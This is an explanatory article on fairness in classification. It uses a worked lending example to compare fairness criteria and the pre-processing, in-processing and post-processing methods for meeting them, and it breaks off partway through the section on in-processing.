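# Fair classification before, during and after training: post-processing compared with pre-processing and in-processing

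## Scores, decisions and three places to intervene

Fair classification is the part of machine learning that studies how automated yes-or-no decisions affect different demographic groups, and how to make those effects more equal. Banks use such decisions when granting credit, employers when choosing among applicants, and courts when judging whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. A model trained only for accuracy often makes more mistakes about one group than about another. Engineers can try to narrow the gap by changing the data before training (pre-processing), changing the training itself (in-processing), or changing only how the trained model's output becomes a decision (post-processing).

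### How a bank turns records into loans

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and has records of past borrowers. Each record contains features X, such as income, existing debts and length of credit history; a protected attribute A, such as race or sex; and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if they defaulted. A learning algorithm looks for a function of the features whose values are close to the recorded outcomes. Least squares, for example, picks the function with the smallest total squared difference between the two. For a new applicant, the function gives a score R, which here is the estimated probability of repayment.

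The best score anyone could compute from this information is the Bayes-optimal score,

r*(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a),

which is the true share of repayers among people with the same features and the same group label. No other function of X and A has a lower squared error. It still leaves uncertainty, since two people with identical records can turn out differently.

To turn a score R into a decision, the bank picks a threshold t and lends (written Ŷ = 1) when R > t. The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a bad loan costs the bank as much as turning away a good customer, a threshold of 1/2 on the Bayes-optimal score minimises the expected cost. But real lenders lose far more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan. The textbook chapter *Classification* supposes a ratio of six to one, at which the bank should lend only when the probability of repayment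 exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. The arithmetic below uses 1/2 for simplicity.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and the model gives only four different scores.

| Score | Group 0: applicants | Group 0: repayers | Group 1: applicants | Group 1: repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
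| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

The base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is 60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1. The score is calibrated within each group, meaning that among people of either group who receive the score r, a share r repays:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

A loan officer can therefore read a score of 0.6 the same way for every applicant. Ordinary training often produces calibration, at least roughly. In an example from *Classification*, a standard random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicts income from US census data and is close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups. Training generally achieves this only if the model can detect group membership from its inputs. Calibration is a weak guarantee. A score that gave everyone in group 0 the value 0.6 and everyone in group 1 the value 0.4 could be perfectly calibrated, yet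 a threshold of 0.5 would grant loans to everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1.

With the four-valued score and a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the bank's decisions look like this:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repays, gets a loan (true positive) | 500 | 200 |
| Repays, gets no loan (false negative) | 100 | 200 |
| Defaults, gets a loan (false positive) | 200 | 100 |
| Defaults, gets no loan (true negative) | 200 | 500 |
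| True positive rate | 500/600 = 83.3% | 200/400 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 200/400 = 50% | 100/600 = 16.7% |
| Share of applicants who get a loan | 70% | 30% |

The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of repayers who get a loan. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of defaulters who get one. The bank makes the correct decision for 70% of the people in each group, so comparing accuracy alone would not reveal any difference between the groups. But a repayer in group 1 has a three in six chance of getting a loan, while a repayer in group 0 has a five in six chance.

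Moving the threshold changes both rates at once. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. At thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the curve for group 0 has false positive rates of 20%, 50% and 80% and true positive rates of 53%, 83% and 97%. At the same thresholds, the curve for group 1 has false positive rates of 3%, 17% and 47% and true positive rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. Post-processing methods choose points on or under these curves.

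### What equal treatment could mean

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The bank misses this criterion by 40 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections to it. First, a bank could satisfy it by selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Second, where base rates differ, the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor, which in the example would lend to exactly the 60% of one group and the 40% of the other who repay.

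Their own criteria compare people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

Equalized odds requires the same false positive rate as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.

A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria, but an imperfect one usually does not, even if it is the best available, because the optimal decision rule generally has different error rates in groups with different base rates. Critics conclude that equalising the rates makes decisions worse for some group than they need to be. Defenders answer that uncertainty will harm somebody, and that unequal error rates tend to put that harm on groups that are already badly off. Both criteria also rely on the recorded outcome as a measure of who deserves the loan. If the records reflect past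 injustice, equalising error rates measured against them does little good.

The fairness criteria reduce a lender's profit by very different amounts. Hardt and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute, and assumed a lender that profits from any group of borrowers in which more than 82% avoid default. They compared each criterion with the profit from choosing the best threshold for each race with no fairness constraint. A single threshold for everybody kept 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures are for one score and one assumed cost ratio, and Hardt and colleagues expect equal opportunity to reduce profit less as the score improves.

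### Why calibration and equalized odds collide

In 2016 a team at the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that among defendants rated high-risk, black and white people reoffended at similar rates. Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. Write p for the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) for P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), which in the bank's case is the share of granted loans that borrowers repay. Then

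FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR,

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates cannot match. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance was unavoidable at any cut-off where the PPVs agreed. ("Positive" there means reoffending, so a false positive harms the person concerned, whereas in lending it hands them a loan.)

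*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a companion result for scores. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for repayers in both groups, and the same average score for defaulters in both groups. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and it can nearly meet them only if the data are close to one of those two cases. The bank's score is calibrated but fails the other two conditions. For example, repayers average 0.67 in group 0 and 0.50 in group 1.

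The theorem concerns a single score. It does not stop a bank from keeping a calibrated score while making decisions that satisfy equalized odds, which matters for post-processing. Suppose the bank lowers the threshold for group 1 to 0.3 and leaves group 0 at 0.5. The score has not changed, so it remains calibrated. The true positive rates for groups 0 and 1 are now close, at 83.3% and 80%, as are the false positive rates, at 50% and 46.7%. The conflict reappears in the repayment rates, with group 0 repaying 71% of its loans and group 1 only 53%.

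### Why deleting the group label does not help

Keeping the protected attribute A out of the process does not necessarily remove the disparity. A rule is attribute-blind if it does not take A as an input when someone uses it. The single threshold of 0.5 ignored group membership but still produced a disparity, because the two groups' scores have different distributions.

Removing A from the model's inputs often changes little either, because other features carry the same information, which researchers call redundant encoding. *Classification* gives the example of browsing data. At the time of writing, visiting Pinterest had a small correlation with being female, far too small to identify anyone's sex, but a browsing history contains many such features, and together they allow a fairly accurate guess. A model that relied on A can therefore infer it from the other features after A is removed,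 and end up as essentially the same function. In the credit study, Hardt and colleagues conclude that where features encode race redundantly, a race-blind lender behaves like one that maximises profit separately for each race.

A small set of hand-picked features may contain no good substitute for A, in which case deleting A does remove information. This can hurt the people the deletion was meant to protect, as when the right medication depends on a factor that correlates with race. Deleting A also does not guarantee uniform treatment. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) presents an in-processing method that produced group-specific thresholds without access to the protected attribute.

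### Accuracy against disparity

Comparing fair classifiers requires measuring both their accuracy and how far they are from the chosen criterion. For equalized odds, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) measures this distance as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate. Four of the bank's options have the following values.

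| Threshold, group 0 / group 1 | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Loans granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 70% | 33.3 points | 1,000 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 | 67% | 3.3 points | 1,300 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 | 67% | 3.3 points | 700 |
| 0.3 / 0.3 | 65% | 33.3 points | 1,500 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 for everyone is a poor choice on these two measures, since a common threshold of 0.5 gives the same gap with higher accuracy. An option with 70% accuracy and a wide gap is neither better nor worse outright than one with 67% accuracy and a narrow gap. The accuracy-fairness Pareto frontier is the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on both measures and better on one. It doesn't account for other differences, such as the number of loans granted. The two options in the middle of the table tie on both measures, but one grants nearly twice as many loans as the other.

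The fairness-accuracy frontier depends on which classifiers are considered. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) defines it over all measurable functions, which makes it a theoretical limit. Cruz and Hardt draw theirs through models they trained. Apart from sampling noise, this frontier can only lie on or inside the theoretical one.

The limit is simplest when there is no fairness constraint. If c is a person's true probability of repaying, the best possible guess about that person is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. The lowest achievable error rate is the average of that quantity over the population. If the bank's scores are Bayes-optimal, this rate is 30%, so no method could exceed 70% accuracy. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) extend the calculation to classifiers under a fairness constraint in *Practical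 Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. How much the constraint reduces accuracy depends on the population, the criterion and how much disparity is still allowed.

Wilms and Heitz state explicitly that, for rules that may depend on the protected attribute, the frontier depends on the population, what the decision-maker values and the fairness measure, not on whether the method is pre-, in- or post-processing. All three families therefore approximate the same curve, and the practical issue is how close each gets with finite data and limited access.

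### Before, during and after training

| Stage of building the model | Family | What changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Pre-processing | The training records or their weights | Raw training data |
| Fitting the model | In-processing | The training objective or algorithm | Raw data and training code |
| Using the model | Post-processing | The rule from score to decision | Scores and group labels, plus outcomes for setting the rule |

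Pre-processing changes the training data before anyone fits a model. The bank might give some past borrowers more weight than others, or transform the features so that they reveal less about group membership. Any standard learning algorithm can then run on the result. The change can also destroy legitimate patterns, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) observes that these methods often lack strong guarantees about how much they will reduce accuracy.

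In-processing changes the training objective or algorithm so that the fitted model meets a fairness constraint, often by adding a penalty for disparity to the error that the algorithm minimises. It is the only one of the three approaches that can weigh accuracy against fairness while the model is learning. The engineer must be able to access and modify the training objective, which the survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes is not always possible.

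Post-processing leaves the model as it is. Hardt and colleagues call the new decision a derived predictor, a rule that uses only the score and the protected attribute, possibly with some added randomness. To set the rule, the bank needs only aggregate statistics on the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes, and to apply it, only the applicant's score and group. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper on a widely known software toolkit for these methods, sorts the families of methods by what the user can change. Someone who can change neither the training data nor the learning procedure, such as a bank that buys its scores from a credit bureau, can use only post-processing.

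Researchers have studied post-processing less than pre-processing or in-processing. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, cite a review of 341 publications that counted 123 on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing, with some evidently in more than one category. Post-processing was also the least used approach in the GitHub projects examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), where 44.8% used in-processing, 37.9% pre-processing and 17.2% post-processing.

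Comparing the three families addresses how best to satisfy a given criterion, but it cannot settle which criterion a lender ought to meet. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way out of the conflict they proved. Some scholars would use error rates only as a diagnostic, and others reject equalising them altogether.

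One answer is a two-stage pipeline that trains the most accurate predictor possible with no fairness constraint, then imposes fairness on the decision rule. This requires little extra computation and lets the bank change its criterion without retraining the model. Cruz and Hardt report that the field has widely assumed this approach to be suboptimal, perhaps because it is so simple. The assumption has some basis, since a model trained without regard to fairness may discard information that a fair decision would need, and adjusting thresholds later cannot recover it. Whether fairness is best imposed in a separate second stage therefore depends on how good the first-stage score is and whether the decision-maker may use the group label.

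## Pre-processing: changing the training data

Pre-processing reverses the two-stage pipeline by addressing fairness before prediction. The crudest change is to delete the protected attribute A, and its effect depends on the dataset. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) trained decision trees with and without that column and measured the gap in positive prediction rates between two groups. When predicting income from US census data, deleting sex slightly increased the gap between men and women, from 16.5 to 16.7 percentage points. On Dutch census data, it cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9. The methods below instead use A to decide how to change the data.

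### Reweighing

If group and outcome were independent, the share of records from group a with outcome y would be P(A = a) × P(Y = y). Kamiran and Calders give each record a weight equal to this expected share divided by the actual one:

w(a, y) = P(A = a) P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

Suppose a bank has records of 50 past borrowers from each group, and 30 in group 0 and 15 in group 1 repaid. Overall, 45% repaid. If repayment were independent of group, repayers from group 0 would make up 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the records. They actually make up 30%, so each one gets a weight of 22.5/30 = 0.75.

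| Records | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, repaid | 30 | 22.5 | 0.75 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 20 | 27.5 | 1.375 |
| Group 1, repaid | 15 | 22.5 | 1.5 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 35 | 27.5 | 0.786 |

After weighting, each group has 22.5 repayers out of 50, a positive rate of 45%. The learning algorithm then minimises the weighted error, so a mistake about a repayer in group 1 counts twice as much as one about a repayer in group 0.

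For algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate or drop records until each of the four cells reaches its expected size. Their more intrusive method, massaging, changes the outcomes themselves. The number of pairs to change is the gap in positive rates times n₀n₁/n, where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes and n is their total. In the example this is 0.3 × 50 × 50/100 = 7.5, which rounds up to 8. The bank would relabel eight defaulters in group 1 as repayers and eight repayers in group 0 as defaulters, starting with those closest to a preliminary model's decision boundary. All these methods equalise positive rates, so they aim at demographic parity and affect true and false positive rates only as a side effect.

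Reweighing treats everyone in a cell alike. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, instead estimate the effect of each record separately. They first train an ordinary model. Then they use influence functions, which approximate how the model would change if one record disappeared, without retraining it. For a record z, the predicted change in the total loss (the error that training minimises) of group a is proportional to

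I(a, z) = Σ ∇L(zⱼ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), summed over the records zⱼ in group a,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. In the simpler of two versions, the method looks for records whose removal would lower the disadvantaged group's loss and raise the other group's. It gives them all one reduced weight, chosen to minimise disparity within a set limit on lost accuracy, and retrains the model. The weights therefore depend on the model that produced them, which Kamiran and Calders' weights do not.

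### Aligning the features

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, change the features and keep the outcomes as they are. They start from the 80% rule, a guideline from US employment regulators under which a selection process is suspect if the disadvantaged group's selection rate is no more than 80% of the other group's. They reason that if nobody can work out a person's group from the features, no algorithm that uses only those features can select the groups at very different rates.

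They make this precise with the balanced error rate, which is the average of the two groups' error rates in predicting group membership. Guessing gives 50%. If even the best predictor has a balanced error rate above 1/2 − β/8, then no decision rule that selects at least a share β of the disadvantaged group can break the 80% rule. For β = 40%, the cut-off is 45%. As β approaches zero, the cut-off approaches the 50% that guessing gives, and the test becomes useless.

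Data that fail the test need repair. The disparate impact remover takes one numerical feature at a time, finds each person's rank within their own group, and substitutes the value at that rank in a common distribution:

x̃ = F*⁻¹(Fₐ(x)).

Here Fₐ(x) is the share of group a with a value of x or less, and F*⁻¹ gives the median of the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, this is the midpoint. Feldman and colleagues illustrate the repair with invented test scores that average 550 for women, with a standard deviation of 100, and 400 for men, with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both end up with 625. The order of people within each group stays the same. A partial repair moves everyone only part of the way. A halfway repair would give the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5.

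The proof that repaired data hide group membership covers only a single feature. With several features, the method repairs each one separately. If income and debt rise together in one group but not in the other, a learning algorithm could still tell the groups apart even after each feature has the same distribution in both groups. The method also requires values that have an order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories from their experiments.

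### Learning a new representation

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace the features altogether. Their algorithm learns a small number of prototypes, which are points in the space of features, and describes each person by the probabilities of belonging to each prototype. The closer a person is to a prototype, the higher that probability. Training chooses the prototypes to minimise

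L = c₁L_group + c₂L_features + c₃L_outcome.

The first term is the absolute difference between the average membership probabilities of group 0 and group 1 for each prototype, summed over all prototypes. The second is the squared error in reconstructing the original features from the prototypes, and the third is the error in predicting the outcome. The constants set the relative importance of the three terms.

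The predicted score is a weighted sum of the membership probabilities, so if the first term reaches zero, the two groups have the same average score. Their score distributions can still differ, so the share of each group above a threshold can differ too. A more flexible model trained later on the same representation could also detect differences between the groups that don't appear in the averages.

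### Tailoring the data to one task

Hiding the group from every possible use of the data may remove more than a particular prediction requires. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, formalise this objection with the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation ρ. It is the largest correlation obtainable between any function of one variable and any function of another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. For any model h,

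ρ(h(X), A) ≤ ρ(X, A),

because every function of h(X) is also a function of X. A feature that reveals someone's sex but has no bearing on the prediction can therefore stay in the data.

Their method learns a transformation that takes a person's features, group and outcome and produces new features X̃ and, optionally, a new outcome Ỹ. It minimises

E[loss(Ỹ, h̃(X̃))] + λ ρ(h̃(X̃), A),

where h̃ is the model with the lowest loss on the transformed data and λ sets the importance of fairness. Separate limits control how far the new features and outcomes may move from the originals. The algorithm fits a neural network to the current version of the data, estimates how strongly its predictions depend on A, adjusts the transformation, and repeats. In a test on photographs of faces, the task was to predict whether the person was smiling, with demographic parity between men and women as the goal. The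 transformation made women smile less and men smile more.

A data provider cannot know which models its customers will train. Sohn and colleagues therefore prove a bound on how much of the improvement carries over from h̃ to another model. The proof assumes that the reference family of models includes the customer's, and that the models are Lipschitz, so a small change in the input can produce only a limited change in the output. The guarantee weakens as the predictions of the customer's model diverge from those of h̃. Tree-based models may violate the Lipschitz condition, and the experimental results were generally more consistent across models without the boosted-tree model.

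### Why act on the data?

One practical advantage of pre-processing is that a statistical office or credit bureau can change a dataset once, before releasing it. The people who later train models on it need no expertise in fairness, and in principle they can use any algorithm.

Another reason Kamiran and Calders gave for reweighing is that it requires the protected attribute only during training, so the resulting decision rule can be attribute-blind. They acknowledge that, in their analysis, the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity comes from giving each group its own cut-off on a score, and they treat that result as an upper limit for methods that do not use A when making decisions. They rejected group-specific cut-offs because a decision-maker might be legally liable for using them, and because it seemed contradictory to use sex or race to make decisions independent of it.

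Methods that transform features lack this advantage. A model trained on repaired test scores also needs repaired scores as input, so the bank must convert each new applicant's features, and the conversion depends on the applicant's group. Sohn and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their own method, since a customer may not have access to the transformation.

### When the records are wrong

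A stronger argument for pre-processing is that it corrects faults where they arise. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau whose records favour white men for senior posts. A model that predicts those records accurately will repeat the preference. They also describe a bank whose records are accurate, and in which ethnicity predicts default because it correlates with whether relatives can help with the mortgage. Reweighing treats both cases the same way, although only the first involves an error in the data.

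The model in *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) can be used to study how well reweighting corrects real errors in training data. In this model, the records for group 0 are accurate and those for group 1 are biased in one or both of two ways. Under-representation bias randomly removes some of group 1's positive records and, in the general version, some negative ones at a different rate. Labelling bias randomly changes some of group 1's positive labels to negative. Enough bias of either kind makes negatives outnumber positives even among the members of group 1 whom the best classifier would accept, so ordinary training rejects the whole group.

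The model also assumes that the best possible classifier, h*, accepts the same share of each group and misclassifies each person independently with the same probability η in both groups. This makes the true base rates equal. Blum and Stangl ask which methods would recover h* from unlimited biased data.

| Method | Missing positive records | Wrong labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the data | Yes | Yes | No |
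| Training under equal opportunity | Yes, on conditions | Yes, on conditions | Yes, on conditions |
| Training under equalized odds | Yes, on conditions | No | No |
| Training under demographic parity | No | No | No |

Their version of reweighting gives group 1's positive records more weight until the group's positive rate matches group 0's. Kamiran and Calders' weights instead change both groups' positive rates to the pooled rate, so in this setting they would also distort group 0's accurate records.

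A small example shows why reweighting fails when the two biases combine. Suppose 200 of the 800 people in group 1 would repay, as would a quarter of group 0. Half of group 1's repayers are wrongly recorded as defaulters, and two-thirds of its real defaulters are missing from the data. That leaves 100 recorded repayers and 300 recorded defaulters. The recorded repayment rate is 25%, the same as in group 0, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the real repayers have negative labels, so rejecting everyone in group 1 produces no more errors on these data than h*, and with slightly more mislabelling it would produce fewer.

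The main theorem concerns training under an equal opportunity constraint. Let q be group 1's share of the population, ν the probability that a positive in group 1 has the wrong label, and b₊ and b₋ the probabilities that group 1's positive and negative records survive in the data. Suppose that both

(1 − q)(1 − 2η) + q[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)b₊ − ηb₋] > 0

and

(1 − q)(1 − 2η) + q[(1 − η)b₋ − η(1 − 2ν)b₊] > 0.

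Then h* has the lowest error on the biased data of all classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on those data. If group 1 makes up at most a third of the population, both conditions hold for every η below 1/4, however severe the bias, as long as some records of each kind remain and some positive labels are correct.

The proof relies on two facts. First, random deletion and mislabelling do not change the share of recorded positives that h* accepts, so h* still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. Second, under the constraint, a classifier that rejects all of group 1 must also reject every recorded positive in group 0, which lowers accuracy too much if group 0 is large and its labels are not too noisy.

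In-processing is therefore the method that handles both biases at once, and it leaves the data unchanged. Reweighting can correct a known, simple fault, but the right correction depends on the exact form of the bias and on the base rates really being equal. Blum and Stangl defend that assumption for some settings, such as crimes that are about equally common in two groups but lead to very different arrest rates. Where base rates differ, matching them introduces an error. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the theorem to arbitrary data distributions and families of classifiers. The extension still requires the most accurate classifier in the family to be fair on the true distribution and, like the original theorem, concerns training under a constraint.

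### How disparity comes back

Even when the labels are right, balanced data do not guarantee balanced decisions. Consider again the bank from the previous section, with 1,000 applicants in each group, of whom 600 in group 0 and 400 in group 1 repay. Reweighing gives repayers in group 0 and defaulters in group 1 a weight of 0.83, and everyone else a weight of 1.25. If the learning algorithm can use A and fits the weighted data perfectly, it turns a true repayment probability r into

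w(a, 1) r / [w(a, 1) r + w(a, 0)(1 − r)].

In group 0, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.73 and one of 0.6 becomes exactly 0.5. In group 1, 0.6 becomes 0.69 and 0.4 becomes exactly 0.5. If the bank lends only when the probability is above 0.5, it approves 40% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. The approval rates still differ by ten percentage points, down from 40 without reweighing, even though the weighted data contain no disparity.

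Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 on the original score would produce the same decisions. In this idealised case, reweighing is an indirect way of setting group-specific thresholds, and other weights could reproduce the optimal fair classifier. But the bank would have to retrain the model to see the effect of each set of weights. Sohn and colleagues note that standard reweighing offers no way to choose the level of fairness.

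The remaining disparity also varies with the learning algorithm. Kamiran and Calders resampled the US census data to remove the gap between men and women, preferring to duplicate or drop borderline records. The gap then fell from 17.9 to 0.1 percentage points for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the outcomes of the most similar people in the data. For a decision tree it fell from 16.5 to 3.3, in an experiment where the classifier could use sex to make predictions.

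Sohn and colleagues found a more complete failure when they tested a rival method that alters images to suit one fixed classifier. The classifier predicted whether a person had blond hair, and the goal was equalized odds between men and women. The method reduced the fixed classifier's disparity score from 0.39 to about 0.20. But when they trained a smaller network on the altered images, its disparity was essentially the same as with the originals. Their own method reduced the smaller network's disparity from 0.34 to 0.11.

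### What the changes cost

Aligning features can destroy information that the prediction needs. Feldman and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on positive outcomes and its accuracy on negative ones. After a full repair by sex, balanced accuracy on US income data fell only from about 74% to 72%. On a German credit dataset repaired fully by age, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the datasets. If so, a data provider would have to test the repair on the task in question to know how much accuracy would be lost.

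Part of a measured loss of accuracy may be harmless. Feldman and colleagues point out that if past decisions were discriminatory, a fairer model should agree with them less often. Experiments that score accuracy against the recorded outcomes cannot distinguish this disagreement from a real loss of predictive power.

Sohn and colleagues also compared their method with two in-processing methods, and report that in-processing generally achieved slightly better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. They expected this because in-processing optimises the final classifier directly for both goals. But they argue that pre-processing works in older systems whose training objective nobody can change, and that it lets a data provider enforce fairness regardless of the skill or intentions of the people who use the data.

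The first part of this reply is sound, but it applies equally to post-processing. The second part overstates their method's guarantee, which depends on customers passing each new person's features through the provider's transformation. A careless or hostile customer could skip that step.

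## In-processing: changing how the model is trained

A bank that trains its own model does not have to change the data and hope that balanced decisions follow. It can make balance a condition of the training itself. Let H be the class of models the bank is willing to use, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. For demographic parity, the bank wants the model h that

minimises err(h) over all h in H, subject to |P(h(X) = 1 | A = a) − P(h(X) = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a,

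where err(h) is the error rate and ε is the largest disparity the bank will accept. Equalized odds has the same form but compares people with the same outcome, so each group has two conditions instead of one.

This problem is hard to solve directly. Many models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that reduces it. This doesn't work for an approval rate, because a tiny change in a parameter usually changes nobody's decision, so the rate's gradient is zero. When an applicant does cross the threshold, the rate jumps. The error rate is also a step function, so ordinary training minimises a smooth loss instead. Replacing the fairness constraint with a smooth version is riskier, because a model can satisfy the smooth version while violating the real constraint.

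### Putting a price on disparity

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, avoid differentiating rates at all. They attach a price λₖ ≥ 0 to each constraint and add the cost of violations to the error, which gives the Lagrangian

L(h, λ) = err(h) + Σₖ λₖ (dₖ(h) − ε),

where dₖ(h) is the disparity that constraint k limits. Solving the original problem then amounts to finding the equilibrium of a game. One player chooses the model to make L as small as possible, and the other chooses the prices to make it as large as possible. While a model violates a constraint, the second player gains by raising its price, until compliance becomes the cheaper option for the first.

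At fixed prices, choosing the model is an ordinary classification task with weighted examples. An approval rate is an average over people, so a price on a group's rate works like a surcharge on approving each of its members. With two groups of equal size, approving someone from the group with the higher rate costs an extra δ, and approving someone from the other group costs δ less, on top of the usual cost of 1 for a mistake. Any learning algorithm that accepts weights can handle this. Reweighing fixes its weights once, before training, whereas this method adjusts them in response to the results. It repeats three steps:

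1. Train a model at the current prices.
2. Measure how far the model violates each constraint on the training data.
3. Multiply each price by a factor that grows exponentially with the violation, then rescale so that the total stays below a cap B.

The final classifier is a mixture that, for each applicant, picks one of the trained models at random and uses its decision. A single model may not be enough. Consider again the bank with 1,000 applicants in each group and scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and suppose the model can use A. If training adds δ to the loss for each approval in group 0 and subtracts δ for each approval in group 1, the rule with the lowest expected loss approves people in group 0 whose score exceeds (1 + δ)/2 and people in group 1 whose score exceeds (1 − δ)/2.

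| Surcharge δ | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 0.2 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Just above 0.2 | 40% | 60% | 64% |

The penalty therefore swings around 0.2. No pair of thresholds equalises the two approval rates unless the bank lends to everyone or to no one. But if the bank uses the first rule for a random third of applicants and the second for the rest, it approves 50% of each group with an accuracy of 66%.

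For demographic parity among |A| groups, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most

16B² log(2|A| + 1)/ν²

trainings, where ν is how far from equilibrium the result may be. With B fixed, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the inverse square of ν. The cap B matters as well, because the guarantee allows an excess violation of about 1/B. Guaranteeing a small violation ε therefore requires a B of around 1/ε, which makes the bound grow like log|A|/(ε²ν²). If ν shrinks in proportion to ε, so that the guarantee on the error rate tightens too, the bound grows like log|A|/ε⁴. For two groups, with B = 10 and ν = 0.01, it comes to about 26 million trainings, and still permits an excess disparity of ten percentage points. Such worst-case figures say little about ordinary use. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, stopped the algorithm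 after ten trainings per run and still found it the strongest of the existing constrained methods they tested.

With the mixture, two identical applicants can get different decisions, and the bank must store and run several models, which *AL-CoLe* (2025), a paper on constrained training, describes as impractical. The mixture also outputs only yes or no, so the bank cannot later move a threshold to meet a limit on, say, bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues instead try a grid of penalty weights and keep the single model with the best trade-off. With two groups, demographic parity requires a search over only one weight. With four groups it requires three, and equalized odds requires six, which they say takes too much computation.

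### Smooth substitutes for rates

Another approach is to replace the rate with something that gradient methods can handle. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, use the signed distance d(x) from a person's features to the model's decision boundary, which is positive for people the model approves. They minimise the usual training loss subject to

|(1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā) d(xᵢ)| ≤ c,

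where N is the number of records, aᵢ is person i's group (0 or 1) and ā is the average of the aᵢ. The left side is the covariance between group and distance. For a linear model such as logistic regression, the constraint keeps the optimisation problem convex, so standard software can find the best solution.

The covariance equals the difference between the two groups' average distances, multiplied by both groups' shares of the population, so it doesn't determine how many people are on each side of the boundary. Suppose all ten applicants in group 0 have a distance of 1, while in group 1 one applicant has a distance of 19 and nine have a distance of −1. Both averages are 1 and the covariance is zero, but the model approves everyone in group 0 and only a tenth of group 1. Zafar and colleagues found that lower covariance went with more equal approval rates in their two datasets, but they acknowledge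 that the link is only empirical.

They also reverse the problem and minimise the covariance subject to a limit on the loss:

L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*),

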